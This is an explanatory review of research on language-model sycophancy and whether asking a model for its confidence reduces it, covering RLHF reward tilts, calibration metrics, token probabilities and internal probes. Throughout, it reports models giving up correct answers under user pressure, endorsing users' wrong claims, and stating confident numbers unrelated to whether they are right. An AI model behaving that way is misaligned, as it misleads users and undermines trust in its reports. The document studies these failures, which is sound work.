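# Does asking a language model how confident it is reduce its tendency to agree with users?

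## Agreement bias, confidence and what would count as a performance

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, computing a probability for every possible next piece at each step. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people use them to check facts, review work and settle arguments. These models tend to side with a user's stated view, whether or not it is right. Researchers usually call this tendency sycophancy, though agreement bias is a plainer name.

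One proposed remedy for agreement bias is a confidence request, a line in the prompt that asks the model how likely its answer is to be right. The model states its confidence in the reply, as a percentage or in a phrase such as "fairly sure". Anyone can add such a line, since it takes only a few words and no access to the model's internals. It is less clear whether the line makes the model less likely to agree with users, because a model can write "85%" without that number reflecting how likely its answer is to be right.

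### What agreement bias looks like and how researchers measure it

In an example of agreement bias from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), a user asked ChatGPT which country produced the most rice in 2020. ChatGPT correctly answered China. The user then wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" ChatGPT apologised and changed its answer to India, which it repeated when the user asked for a final answer. The user had given no reason and suggested no other answer. The only change was user pressure, which means anything in the user's messages that pushes the model towards or away from an answer, such as an opinion, a challenge or an appeal to authority.

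The usual way to put a number on this is to ask the same questions twice, once plainly and once with a user's wrong opinion attached, and subtract:

$$\text{agreement bias} = \text{accuracy without the opinion} - \text{accuracy with it}$$

Even a tentative suggestion from a user can affect a model's answer. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure", with the largest fall in Meta's LLaMA 2. Arvin (2025), in *Check My Work?*, ran a classroom version in which a student mentions an answer while asking for help. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, got 68% right when the student mentioned no answer. Its accuracy fell by up to 15 points when the student mentioned a wrong answer and rose by up to 14.7 when the student mentioned the right one. The two shifts are almost equal, as one would expect if the model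 drifts towards whatever answer the student mentions.

A model should agree with a user who is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore count only inappropriate agreement, in which the model endorses a user's claims, wishes or self-image when it should have corrected the user, added a caveat or kept its position.

The subtraction also doesn't show what replaced the lost correct answers. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three models 12,165 yes/no questions and allowed "Uncertain" as a third reply. When the user stated a wrong belief, the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.2 (with step-by-step reasoning switched off) fell from 51.5% to 47.4%, an agreement bias of 4.1 points. But its wrong answers rose by only 1.1 points, and the other 3 points went to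 "Uncertain". A model that switches from a correct answer to "Uncertain" loses accuracy without agreeing with the user, and a remedy that works by encouraging doubt could easily cause more of these switches.

The rice exchange is also rather dated, as current models seldom give up correct answers on simple facts. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had a scripted user push a chosen answer for three turns with eight recent models, again with reasoning off. The models ended up adopting the user's wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations about simple facts and 29.7% of those about logic puzzles where refuting the user means combining many clues. On personal choices, which have no correct answer, they endorsed the user's preference 77.0% of the time.

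Models gave way to users in 35.5% of conversations about hard puzzles they could not solve, but in only 3.5% of those about hard puzzles they could solve. When Yang and colleagues reran two of the models at maximum reasoning, the concessions on puzzles disappeared. This suggests that much of the remaining agreement bias on hard questions comes from models that have no reliable answer of their own and follow a user who sounds sure.

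### Why models agree, and why they sound certain

The common explanation for agreement bias is that developers train models on human approval. They start with a base model, trained only to predict text, and train it further to follow requests and please raters, which produces an instruction-tuned model. The best-known method for this second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a separate program called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters like answers that agree with the user, the reward model can learn to score those answers higher, and training on its scores can make the language model agree more.

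Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how far a small tilt can travel. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by

$$e^{\beta r}$$

where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is how hard the training pushes, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Take a prompt containing a user's mistake, on which the untrained model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. Say agreeing earns one unit more reward. At *β* = 1, agreement rises to 40%; at *β* = 2, it reaches 65%. The same arithmetic runs the other way when corrections earn more, so everything depends on which side the reward favours. Testing public reward models on prompts with a user's error in them, Shapira and colleagues found that agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

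Researchers disagree about how much of this tilt comes from the raters. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 human comparisons and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a weaker preference for agreement in three datasets. In the dataset with the largest gap, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time; in another, the difference was 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often largest where the user was right. "People reward flattery" is therefore too simple an explanation, although a model could still learn that agreement is rewarded from cases where the agreement was deserved.

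Training for approval is probably an important cause of agreement bias, but it isn't the only one. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) followed five families of small open models from base model to release. Every base model already shifted towards an answer that someone in the prompt had claimed, and shifted further for a professor than for a stranger with a poor record. When asked only "Are you sure?", base models mostly kept their answers, while every version with further training dropped them more often. In one family, this happened most after the models had been trained to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences.

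The same kind of training appears to push up stated confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached a high confidence score to one copy of each answer and a low score to another, then ran both through reward models. The reward models consistently gave the confident copy a higher reward, even when the answer was bad. Stated confidence also clustered near the top of the scale in language models that had been through preference training, whereas it was spread out in their predecessors.

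Raters seem to penalize hedging more than they reward certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatically certain ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The human preferences showed a similar penalty for hedging and no bonus for emphasis. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five newer reward models in *One Bias After Another*, and all five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with a hedge.

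Those five reward models also sided with a user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time on questions they could otherwise judge correctly. Fein and colleagues could reduce the penalty on hedging by removing a single direction from a reward model's internal activity, but the same method didn't fix the agreement problem and also damaged useful agreement. Teaching a model to express doubt may therefore do little to reduce its tendency to agree with users.

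### Measuring whether confidence means anything

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. If a model answers ten questions with 90% confidence each time and gets six right, its accuracy is 60%, which is 30 percentage points below its confidence.

Expected calibration error (ECE) extends this to a model that uses several confidence levels. One sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

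$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_g - \text{confidence}_g\bigr|$$

Here *n<sub>g</sub>* is the number of answers in a group and *N* the number overall. With a single group, as in the example, the ECE is 0.30.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged across answers, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The six right answers each contribute (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and the four wrong ones each contribute (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 3.30, and dividing by ten answers gives a score of 0.33.

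Suppose the model instead states 60% every time and changes none of its answers. The gap closes and the Brier score drops to 0.24. This hardly helps a user, because the four wrong answers carry the same stated confidence as the six right ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model can push ECE towards zero just by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. The Brier score is harder to game because it is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster does best on average by reporting its actual probability estimate.

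What the constant 60% lacks is any power to sort answers, and AUROC measures that power. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. At 0.5 the number is no better than guessing. Suppose the model instead states 80% on five questions, of which it gets four right, and 40% on the other five, of which it gets two right:

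| Confidence stated on the ten answers | Right answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 6 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% on all ten | 6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% on five, 40% on five | 6 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

Only the last row gives a reader reason to check some answers before others. However, AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures, so a model that stated 99% and 98% instead of 80% and 40% would still score 0.71, even though neither figure would prompt a reader to check the answer.

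All of these measures work equally well on token probability, which is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer. Researchers can compute it from the model's raw output scores without asking the model how confident it is.

### What a confidence request might do

Asking for confidence could reduce agreement because it lets a model express doubt without giving in. A model that must give a bare answer to a user who has just disagreed can either contradict the user or give in, but one that also reports its confidence can keep its answer and put 60% beside it. If many concessions happen on problems the model cannot solve, as with the puzzles of Yang and colleagues, expressing doubt is also more accurate. But the training just described penalises doubt, and an early result was discouraging. In *BrokenMath* (2025), a test of mathematical proofs, picking among 16 sampled responses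 by their reported confidence barely reduced agreement.

A hypothetical example shows what would count as success. A model gets 80 of 100 questions right when the user offers no opinion and 60 when the user backs a wrong answer, so its agreement bias is 20 points. A researcher then adds the confidence request to both versions of every question.

If the request corrects the answers, the 60 climbs towards 80. A smaller gap between the two scores is not enough to show this, because the gap would also shrink if the 80 fell to 65, with no improvement in the answers. The researcher should also check the questions on which the user is right. Liu and colleagues explicitly instructed Qwen-Plus, an Alibaba model, not to accommodate the user, with reasoning on. Accuracy rose from 56.1% to 63.3% when the user was wrong, but fell from 71.0% to 64.4% when the user was right. The instruction made the model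 less responsive to users in general, which on these figures improves overall accuracy only if users are wrong at least about 48% of the time.

The request may instead leave the answers unchanged but add a useful warning. The model still gets 60 answers right and 40 wrong, but it states lower confidence on the wrong ones. An AUROC well above 0.5 on answers given under pressure would be evidence of this. A good AUROC on neutral questions would not be enough, since pressure may make the stated confidence less informative. The warning also has to fall mainly on wrong answers. With DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning off, the instruction that Liu and colleagues tested cut wrong answers from 22.1% to 15.8% when the user was wrong, while right answers stayed at about 47% and "Uncertain" answers made up the difference.

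In a performance, the model gives a number because the prompt asked for one, and the number is unrelated to the chance of being right. Accuracy stays at 60 and AUROC is near 0.5. The number might be a fixed 90%. It might also depend on the user, rising when the model agrees with someone who sounds certain and falling after any objection, whether or not the answer was right. Low calibration error cannot rule out a performance, as the constant 60% in the table shows.

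Finally, the request may make agreement worse and lower accuracy from 60 to, say, 50. This is plausible because "How confident are you?" resembles "Are you sure?", the question that led the model to change its answer from China to India, and a model might treat it as another sign that the user is unhappy with the answer. Even if accuracy holds steady, the request could do milder harm, because a user whose mistake is repeated back with "95%" attached seems to have gained a second opinion. To detect this, one could check whether the model states higher confidence in wrong answers when the user endorses them than when it reaches them unprompted.

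A single model could show different effects on different kinds of question, so an average over all of them may mislead. None of these tests applies to the personal choices on which Yang and colleagues found the most agreement, because those choices have no right answer against which to measure accuracy or calibration.

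## Stated confidence and token probabilities compared

A researcher can measure a model's confidence by asking it for a number, computing the probability of the words in its answer, asking it whether the answer is true, or repeating the question many times and counting how often the same answer comes back. An ordinary user sees only the number, but researchers can check it against the other three measures. For example, a stated 95% looks suspicious if the model gives a different answer half the time.

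### A number or a phrase in the reply

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) introduced a confidence prompt that later studies have reused. Researchers ask the model for its best guess and a probability from 0.0 to 1.0 that the guess is right, then use a small program to extract both from the reply. Other researchers ask for a score from 0 to 10 and divide it by ten.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 leading models this way without seeing any internal scores, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Small models can be less cooperative. When Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, asked for a percentage from 0 to 100, they had to discard about three quarters of the replies from Meta's Llama-3-8B, because the model often left out the label that marked the number.

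A bigger problem is that stated confidence scores cluster at a few values. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, found that small base models mostly stated 8 or 10 out of 10. A very high example score in the prompt pushed the replies towards 8–10, and two identical example scores made them less varied.

Confidence phrases such as "likely" have to be converted into numbers before their calibration can be measured. Tian and colleagues had models choose from a list running from "almost certain" to "almost no chance", then assigned each phrase a number in two ways, using either a survey of 123 people or the model's accuracy on separate questions where it had chosen the same phrase. For ChatGPT on science questions, the ECE was 0.166 with the survey values and 0.064 with the accuracy values. The phrases therefore carried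 information, but a reader who took them in their usual sense would have been misled. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found a similar problem in newer models, which put probability words in much the same order as people do but attach inflated values to them.

Someone with access to token probabilities can recover some of the detail that bunching hides. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a hybrid that stops the model after "0." and reads the probability *P(d)* of each possible next digit:

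$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right)$$

If the model puts half its probability on 8 and half on 9, this gives 0.90, but the written reply would show only one of the two digits.

### The probability of the answer's words

The pieces in which a model writes its answer are called tokens. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a question *x* is the product of the probabilities of its *T* tokens, each computed from everything before it:

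$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\; p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

Computing this requires an open model or a developer who releases the probabilities, and many closed models don't offer them.

The method is at its best on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. One takes the raw score *z* of each option's letter and rescales the scores so that the probabilities sum to one:

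$$p(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that Anthropic's largest base models of the time were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. But token probabilities can also reflect a model's preference for a particular position in the list of options. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, asked every question several times with the options rotated to average out this preference.

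Free text brings in a worse problem, because there are many ways to word the same answer. In an example from Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, a model asked for the capital of France writes "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The token probability of "Paris" is 0.5, but the model names Paris 90% of the time. To get the second figure, one has to add up every wording *s* that has the same meaning *c*:

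$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

Length also lowers the product. If every token has probability 0.9, an answer of four tokens scores 0.66 and one of ten tokens scores 0.35. The usual correction is to take the geometric mean, $p(y \mid x)^{1/T}$, which gives 0.9 for both. But the geometric mean can hide a low probability on the most important word. Suppose a six-token sentence has five routine tokens at 0.99 and a city name at 0.3. The product is 0.29, but the geometric mean is 0.81, which suggests fairly high confidence despite the low probability of the city name.

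Training on human approval distorts the probabilities further by concentrating them on the responses that earn the most reward. Kadavath and colleagues found that their approval-trained models looked badly miscalibrated, but that they could largely fix this by dividing all the raw scores by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities. If two options' scores differ by 5, this lowers the probability of the higher-scoring option from 99% to 88% and keeps their order the same. The fact that such a crude fix worked suggests that training had mostly exaggerated the probabilities and left much of the information in them intact, at least in 2022.

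### Asking whether the answer is true

P(True) gets round the wording problem by turning any answer into a two-way choice. Kadavath and colleagues first had the model answer a question such as who was the first US president. They then showed it the question and the proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and read off the probability of "(A)":

$$P(\text{True}) = p(\text{“(A)”} \mid \text{question, proposed answer, true-or-false prompt})$$

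Asking the model a true-or-false question is a kind of confidence request, but the confidence comes from the probability of the model's reply. The method therefore requires access to token probabilities, unless one repeats the question and counts the replies.

With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually near 50%. Calibration improved with 20 examples. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them helped it tell right answers from wrong ones, mainly on questions with short answers. A model tends to judge its own answers plausible, a weakness of the method that matters for agreement bias. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could judge the answers of smaller models more easily than their own.

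### Agreement among repeated samples

The last method needs nothing but text. One asks the same question *n* times with some randomness switched on, groups the answers by meaning, and takes the share in the largest group:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{answers in the largest group}}{n}$$

If eight of ten replies name Paris, in any wording, the confidence is 0.8. With enough samples, this approaches *p(c | x)* from the Paris example, so agreement among replies estimates the answer's token probability summed over its wordings.

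Kuhn and colleagues also proposed a measure that uses the whole spread of answers, which they call semantic entropy:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x)$$

Semantic entropy is zero when every answer means the same thing and rises as the answers spread across different meanings. In the Paris example, the entropy is 0.94 if one counts the three wordings as separate answers, and 0.33 if one counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer.

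This method needs about ten calls to the model for every question, plus a second model to group the answers. It also gives a perfect score to a model that makes the same mistake every time.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested when agreement among a model's sampled answers is calibrated. They used models of up to 70 billion parameters and four sets of questions. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in one word or one sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step before answering. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated.

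Their explanation is that training a base model tends to correct miscalibration when the correction is easy. Suppose a model gives one answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. It would predict its training text better if it shifted some probability away from that answer. But it can make this shift only if it can predict its answer before writing the first word. It can't do that when it reasons step by step, because the answer depends on reasoning it has not yet written. Current chatbots are tuned and often reason before they answer, so there is little reason to expect this sort of calibration from them by default.

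### Why the two signals need not match

Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that many comparisons of stated confidence with token probability rest on a confusion. The token probability of an answer is the chance that the model will produce it. Stated confidence is supposed to be the chance that the answer is correct:

$$p(\text{model writes } a \mid q) \quad\text{and}\quad p(a \text{ is correct} \mid q)$$

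Wagner and Abend use a biased coin to show how the probability a model gives an answer can differ from its chance of being right. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time and a model has to guess the next toss. If it says "heads" 70% of the time and "tails" 30% of the time, it will be right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. If it always says "heads", it will be right 70% of the time. A model trained to give correct answers should therefore learn to say "heads" with probability close to 1, though its chance of being right will still be 0.7. Researchers who compare the two numbers would report overconfidence, which Wagner and Abend call "a category error".

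Two models could also assign identical token probabilities to a factual answer while differing greatly in how likely they are to be right. Suppose both give someone's date of birth as 22 March 1958, one flatly and the other adding that it isn't sure. If neither has a better candidate, both should produce that date every time.

A different problem with base models is that they learn to match text, and people do not mention things in proportion to how common they are. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

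They recommend having the model state probabilities explicitly, because a model that aims for accuracy then has a reason to give its actual estimate. They concede that current models often do this badly, but see this as a flaw in the models that further training could fix.

The argument shows that a gap between the two signals doesn't prove the report is false, but it is less convincing as a reason to set token probability aside. Token probability can differ from the chance of being right and still rise and fall with it, as the repair by Kadavath and colleagues suggests. Much the same objection also applies to stated confidence. "95%" is text too, and a model trained on approval learns to write whatever number earns reward, which in the tests by Leng and colleagues was a high one. Training rewards honest reports only if it checks the number against the facts.

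The distinction also matters when a user pushes for an answer. The user's opinion could make a model more likely to write that answer without changing any estimate the model has of whether the answer is true. Token probability would then rise without a rise in honestly stated confidence. So a rise in token probability under pressure shows that the model has become more likely to give the user's answer, but it doesn't show whether any such estimate has also risen.

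### Which signal is better calibrated

In 2023, stated confidence seemed to be better calibrated than token probabilities. Tian and colleagues tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2's chat model on trivia, science questions and common misconceptions. The closed models did not release token probabilities, so for those the researchers used agreement among ten samples instead. On trivia, ChatGPT's stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.068, against 0.140 for sample agreement (lower is better). For GPT-4 the figures were 0.024 and 0.078.

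The advantage was less uniform than the paper's title suggests. On science questions, asking for a single stated number lowered ChatGPT's ECE only from 0.256 to 0.234. ECE fell to 0.065 when the prompt asked for four guesses with a probability for each, which means much of the gain there came from having the model list alternatives. Claude 1 did worse with a stated number on the same questions (0.265 against 0.216). On trivia, ChatGPT's stated confidence was hardly better than sampling at separating right answers from wrong ones.

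All of those models are long out of date. In the broadest recent comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight tasks with fixed answer options. For every answer, they recorded the model's stated confidence from 0 to 10 and the token probability of the chosen option. The average correlation between the two on individual answers was 0.135. At that correlation, each measure accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other.

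Zhang and colleagues averaged stated confidence and token probability for every combination of model, task and prompt. Among tuned models, the correlation between the two averages was practically zero. It was 0.48 when base models were included, mostly because tuned models score higher than base models on both signals.

The correlation is weak partly because the larger tuned models often had token probabilities close to 1 and stated scores near the top of the scale, and numbers that barely vary can't correlate much. Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel, in which many different internal states produce the same "9". The correlation also varied a lot by model family, averaging 0.34 for Qwen2.5 and 0.06 for Llama 3 in their comparisons of successive versions.

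A high correlation between stated confidence and token probabilities does not show that either is right. In one task, the models had to spot the humorous misspelling of a band or film title, such as "the polling stones". Accuracy was fairly low, yet the two signals agreed unusually well, possibly because both depended on how familiar a spelling looked.

The effect of tuning is clearer in calibration against the correct answers. The ECE of stated confidence was 0.287 in tuned models and 0.191 in base models. The ECE of token probability was 0.286 in tuned models and between 0.13 and 0.14 in base models, depending on the prompt. Token probability was therefore the better signal before tuning, but after tuning it was as poor as stated confidence.

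Token probabilities can be better calibrated than stated confidence if they are first corrected using questions with known answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), corrected token probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) of 0.03–0.11 across four models, against 0.16–0.27 for stated confidence. The comparison isn't quite fair, because stated confidence was not corrected in this way. The two signals may also measure different things. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would later commit to its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

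Grimbly compared English with 16 African languages on the same translated exam questions. Stated confidence was worse calibrated than token probability in the African languages but not in English. Token probability also performed worse in the African languages than in English, with an AUROC of 0.60 compared with 0.82.

Stated confidence scores can still be somewhat useful when they are badly calibrated. Zhang and colleagues drew 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1-nano. A simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time, and a vote weighted by each answer's stated confidence was right 78.3% of the time. This was a small test on one model, and the prompt for the simple vote didn't ask for confidence, so the difference in prompts may explain some of the gain.

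There is little public evidence of this kind about the most widely used models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### How the choice of prompt can reverse the result

Published comparisons disagree partly because an answer's token probability depends on the text before it, and researchers choose that text differently. Kim and Kang measured how much this choice matters, using five tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions, for 20 combinations. In each combination, they held fixed the model's answer, its stated confidence and the verdict on whether the answer was right, and changed only the text before the answer when computing its token score (the geometric mean described above).

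| Text before the answer | Average token score | AUROC of token score | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.702 |
| The question with an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.722 | 0.702 |
| The confidence request that produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.702 |

Stated confidence appears clearly better at separating right answers from wrong ones when the prompt is the question alone, but token probability appears better when the prompt is the one that produced the answers. The better measure changed in 13 of the 20 combinations, and in eight of those the margins were too large to attribute to chance. This reversal also appeared in models with up to 72 billion parameters.

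Most of the change came from the instruction to answer briefly, probably because of the wording problem. After a bare question, a chat model is likely to begin with a full sentence, so the single word "Paris" is an improbable opening even if that sentence would almost certainly name Paris. Adding the request for a probability barely changed how well the token score sorted the answers, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that removing the request left accuracy unchanged.

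ECE doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low. The token score's average ECE was 0.309 with the question alone and 0.308 with the full confidence request, but the scores were mostly too low with the question alone and too high in every combination with the full request.

Stated confidence did not look reliable in the experiment either. The models stated 91% confidence on average for their right answers and 81% for their wrong ones. Their stated confidence also seems to depend on how an answer is worded. Kim and Kang inserted answers of their own choosing and had the model fill in the probability. On trivia questions, giving a correct answer in its standard form instead of another accepted form raised stated confidence by 11 points, while replacing a plausible wrong answer with the correct one raised it by only 7.

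When Kim and Kang offered lettered options instead, the ranking of the two signals by AUROC never reversed. This objection therefore applies less to the results of Zhang and colleagues, which come from tasks with fixed options, than to comparisons based on free text.

A correction or cut-off worked out with one prompt may fail with another. Kim and Kang fitted corrections to the token scores from one prompt and applied them to the scores of the same answers under another. In all 20 combinations, the Brier scores were worse than with corrections fitted to the second prompt. A user's opinion also changes the text before the answer, so a cut-off such as "send anything below 70% to a person", if chosen on neutral questions, needs testing again on questions where the user has already taken a side.

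## What the stated number tracks

A model's stated confidence may reflect how ready it is to stand by its answer, even when it is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. The experiment by Kumaran mentioned earlier suggests this, including on questions where no user has offered an opinion. Such a number would be tied to what the model does next, but it would not be the estimate of correctness that the prompt asked for.

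### Answering, rating and then deciding

The design is adapted from experiments in which a rat picks left or right based on a smell, then either waits for a delayed reward or gives up and starts a new trial. How long it is willing to wait shows how sure it was of its choice. In Kumaran's version, a model first answers a multiple-choice question, giving only the option. In a separate call, it sees the question and its answer and rates how likely the answer is to be right, either with one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or with a number from 0 to 100. In a third call, it either commits, which sends the answer to a fictitious user, or abstains, which sends "I don't know". The earlier prompts do not mention abstaining, so the model cannot choose its rating to fit a decision it expects to make.

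Four models did this without step-by-step reasoning: Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen 3 235B. They answered short factual questions with four options and harder science questions with ten. Kumaran also recorded the token probability of each chosen option and calibrated these probabilities using separate questions with known answers.

The ten phrases separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly, with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.65 across the eight combinations of model and question set. Token probability did better, at 0.62 to 0.80. Confidence stated as a number from 0 to 100 separated them about as weakly as the phrases did. On the science questions, Gemma 4 gave more than 98% of its answers a confidence of 100.

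Kumaran then calculated how well each signal predicted the later decision and subtracted:

$$\text{gap} = \text{AUROC for abstaining} - \text{AUROC for being right}$$

If a signal predicts abstaining only because models withhold wrong answers more often, its gap should be near zero. The median gap was 0.02 for token probability, 0.13 for the ten phrases, and 0.20 for the 0–100 numbers. Every model abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points, so the decisions to abstain did carry some information about whether an answer was right.

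The third prompt urged caution and warned that some questions had no correct option, which could have distorted the decisions. Without that warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on the factual questions fell from 72% to 35%, but the difference between the two signals remained.

Four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, showed the same pattern on four sets of questions. The gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of 0.16. But token probability lost its advantage in these models. Kumaran could compute it for seven combinations, and stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better in four of them. A reasoning model has usually settled on one option before it writes its final answer, so the token probability is close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound. Stated confidence may therefore be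 the better signal for current models that reason before answering, though both signals are weak.

### Could an honest number produce the same gap?

A stated number may predict a model's decisions better than it predicts whether the answers are right, but this gap does not prove that the number contains anything besides an estimate of being right. The calibrated model in the earlier example states 80% on five answers and 40% on five others, and its AUROC for being right is 0.71. If it withholds every answer it rates below 60%, the number predicts every decision correctly. Its AUROC for abstaining is then 1 and the gap is 0.29, more than twice the median that Kumaran found for the phrases. The gap arises because the number determines the decision but gives only a probability that the answer is right.

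Kumaran's reply was to remove from stated confidence whatever it shares with token probability, and to see what the remainder predicts. This means fitting a straight line,

$$\text{stated confidence} = a + b \times \text{token probability} + \text{remainder},$$

and keeping the last term. Token probability stands in here for the evidence the model has about its answer. If stated confidence is only a noisy reading of that evidence, Kumaran argued, the remainder should be noise and predict nothing. If it also contains a readiness to commit, the remainder should predict the decision but not the truth.

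| Median across eight combinations | Stated confidence (phrases) | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gap before the shared part is removed | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Remainder's AUROC for being right | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Remainder's AUROC for abstaining | 0.64 | 0.63 |

After Kumaran removed token probability from stated confidence, the remainder predicted abstaining in all eight combinations but was no better than chance at identifying right answers. In some combinations, answers with a higher remainder were slightly more often wrong. When Kumaran instead removed stated confidence from token probability, the remainder still predicted both abstaining and correctness.

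This answers the simplest form of the objection, but the stated number could still be the model's best estimate of being right. A model might overrate its answers about famous people because it mistakes familiarity for knowledge. If it uses the same mistaken estimate to rate an answer and to decide whether to commit, the mistake will affect both, and the remainder would predict the decision but not whether the answer is correct. The rating and the decision also have more in common with each other than either has with token probability, because both come from prompts that show the model its earlier answer and ask it to judge that answer.

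Kumaran accepts part of this. A subjective estimate can be badly calibrated and still count as confidence, and Kumaran does not deny that stated confidence carries some information about the truth. But the analysis shows that a substantial part of the number is unrelated to being right and carries over into the model's behavior.

### Confidence inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for confidence before the model states it. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a probe, which is a simple classifier, to predict something from those activations, such as whether the model's answer is right. The probe's learned weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are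 at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained one probe to predict a model's accuracy and another to predict its stated confidence. They used open models from three families, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the share of repeated attempts that the model got right. But the cosine similarity between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so the directions were nearly perpendicular. Perpendicular directions can still carry related signals, so Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each signal. These sets were about as far apart as sets chosen at random.

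The researchers conclude that the model has the information it needs but doesn't use it when it states a number. To test this, they used steering, adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes. For each question, they steered the stated confidence towards a target set by the accuracy probe. On maths problems, the ECE of Mistral-7B fell from 0.351 to 0.033.

That result shows that the activations contain enough information for a good estimate of accuracy. It is weaker evidence that the model has such an estimate, because the probe learned from many graded answers. For example, the probe might have learned that the model tends to get long geometry problems wrong, even if the model doesn't represent its own chance of success.

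*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) raises the same difficulty in forecasting. It found that probes were much better calibrated than the confidence stated by a model trained to predict world events. The same was true of two general-purpose models, for which the probes were trained on 11,835 forecasts with known outcomes. The forecasting model's answer and confidence were also largely settled before it began to reason, and the researchers could recover both by making it answer immediately. In that model at least, the confidence stated after a long chain of reasoning depends little on that reasoning.

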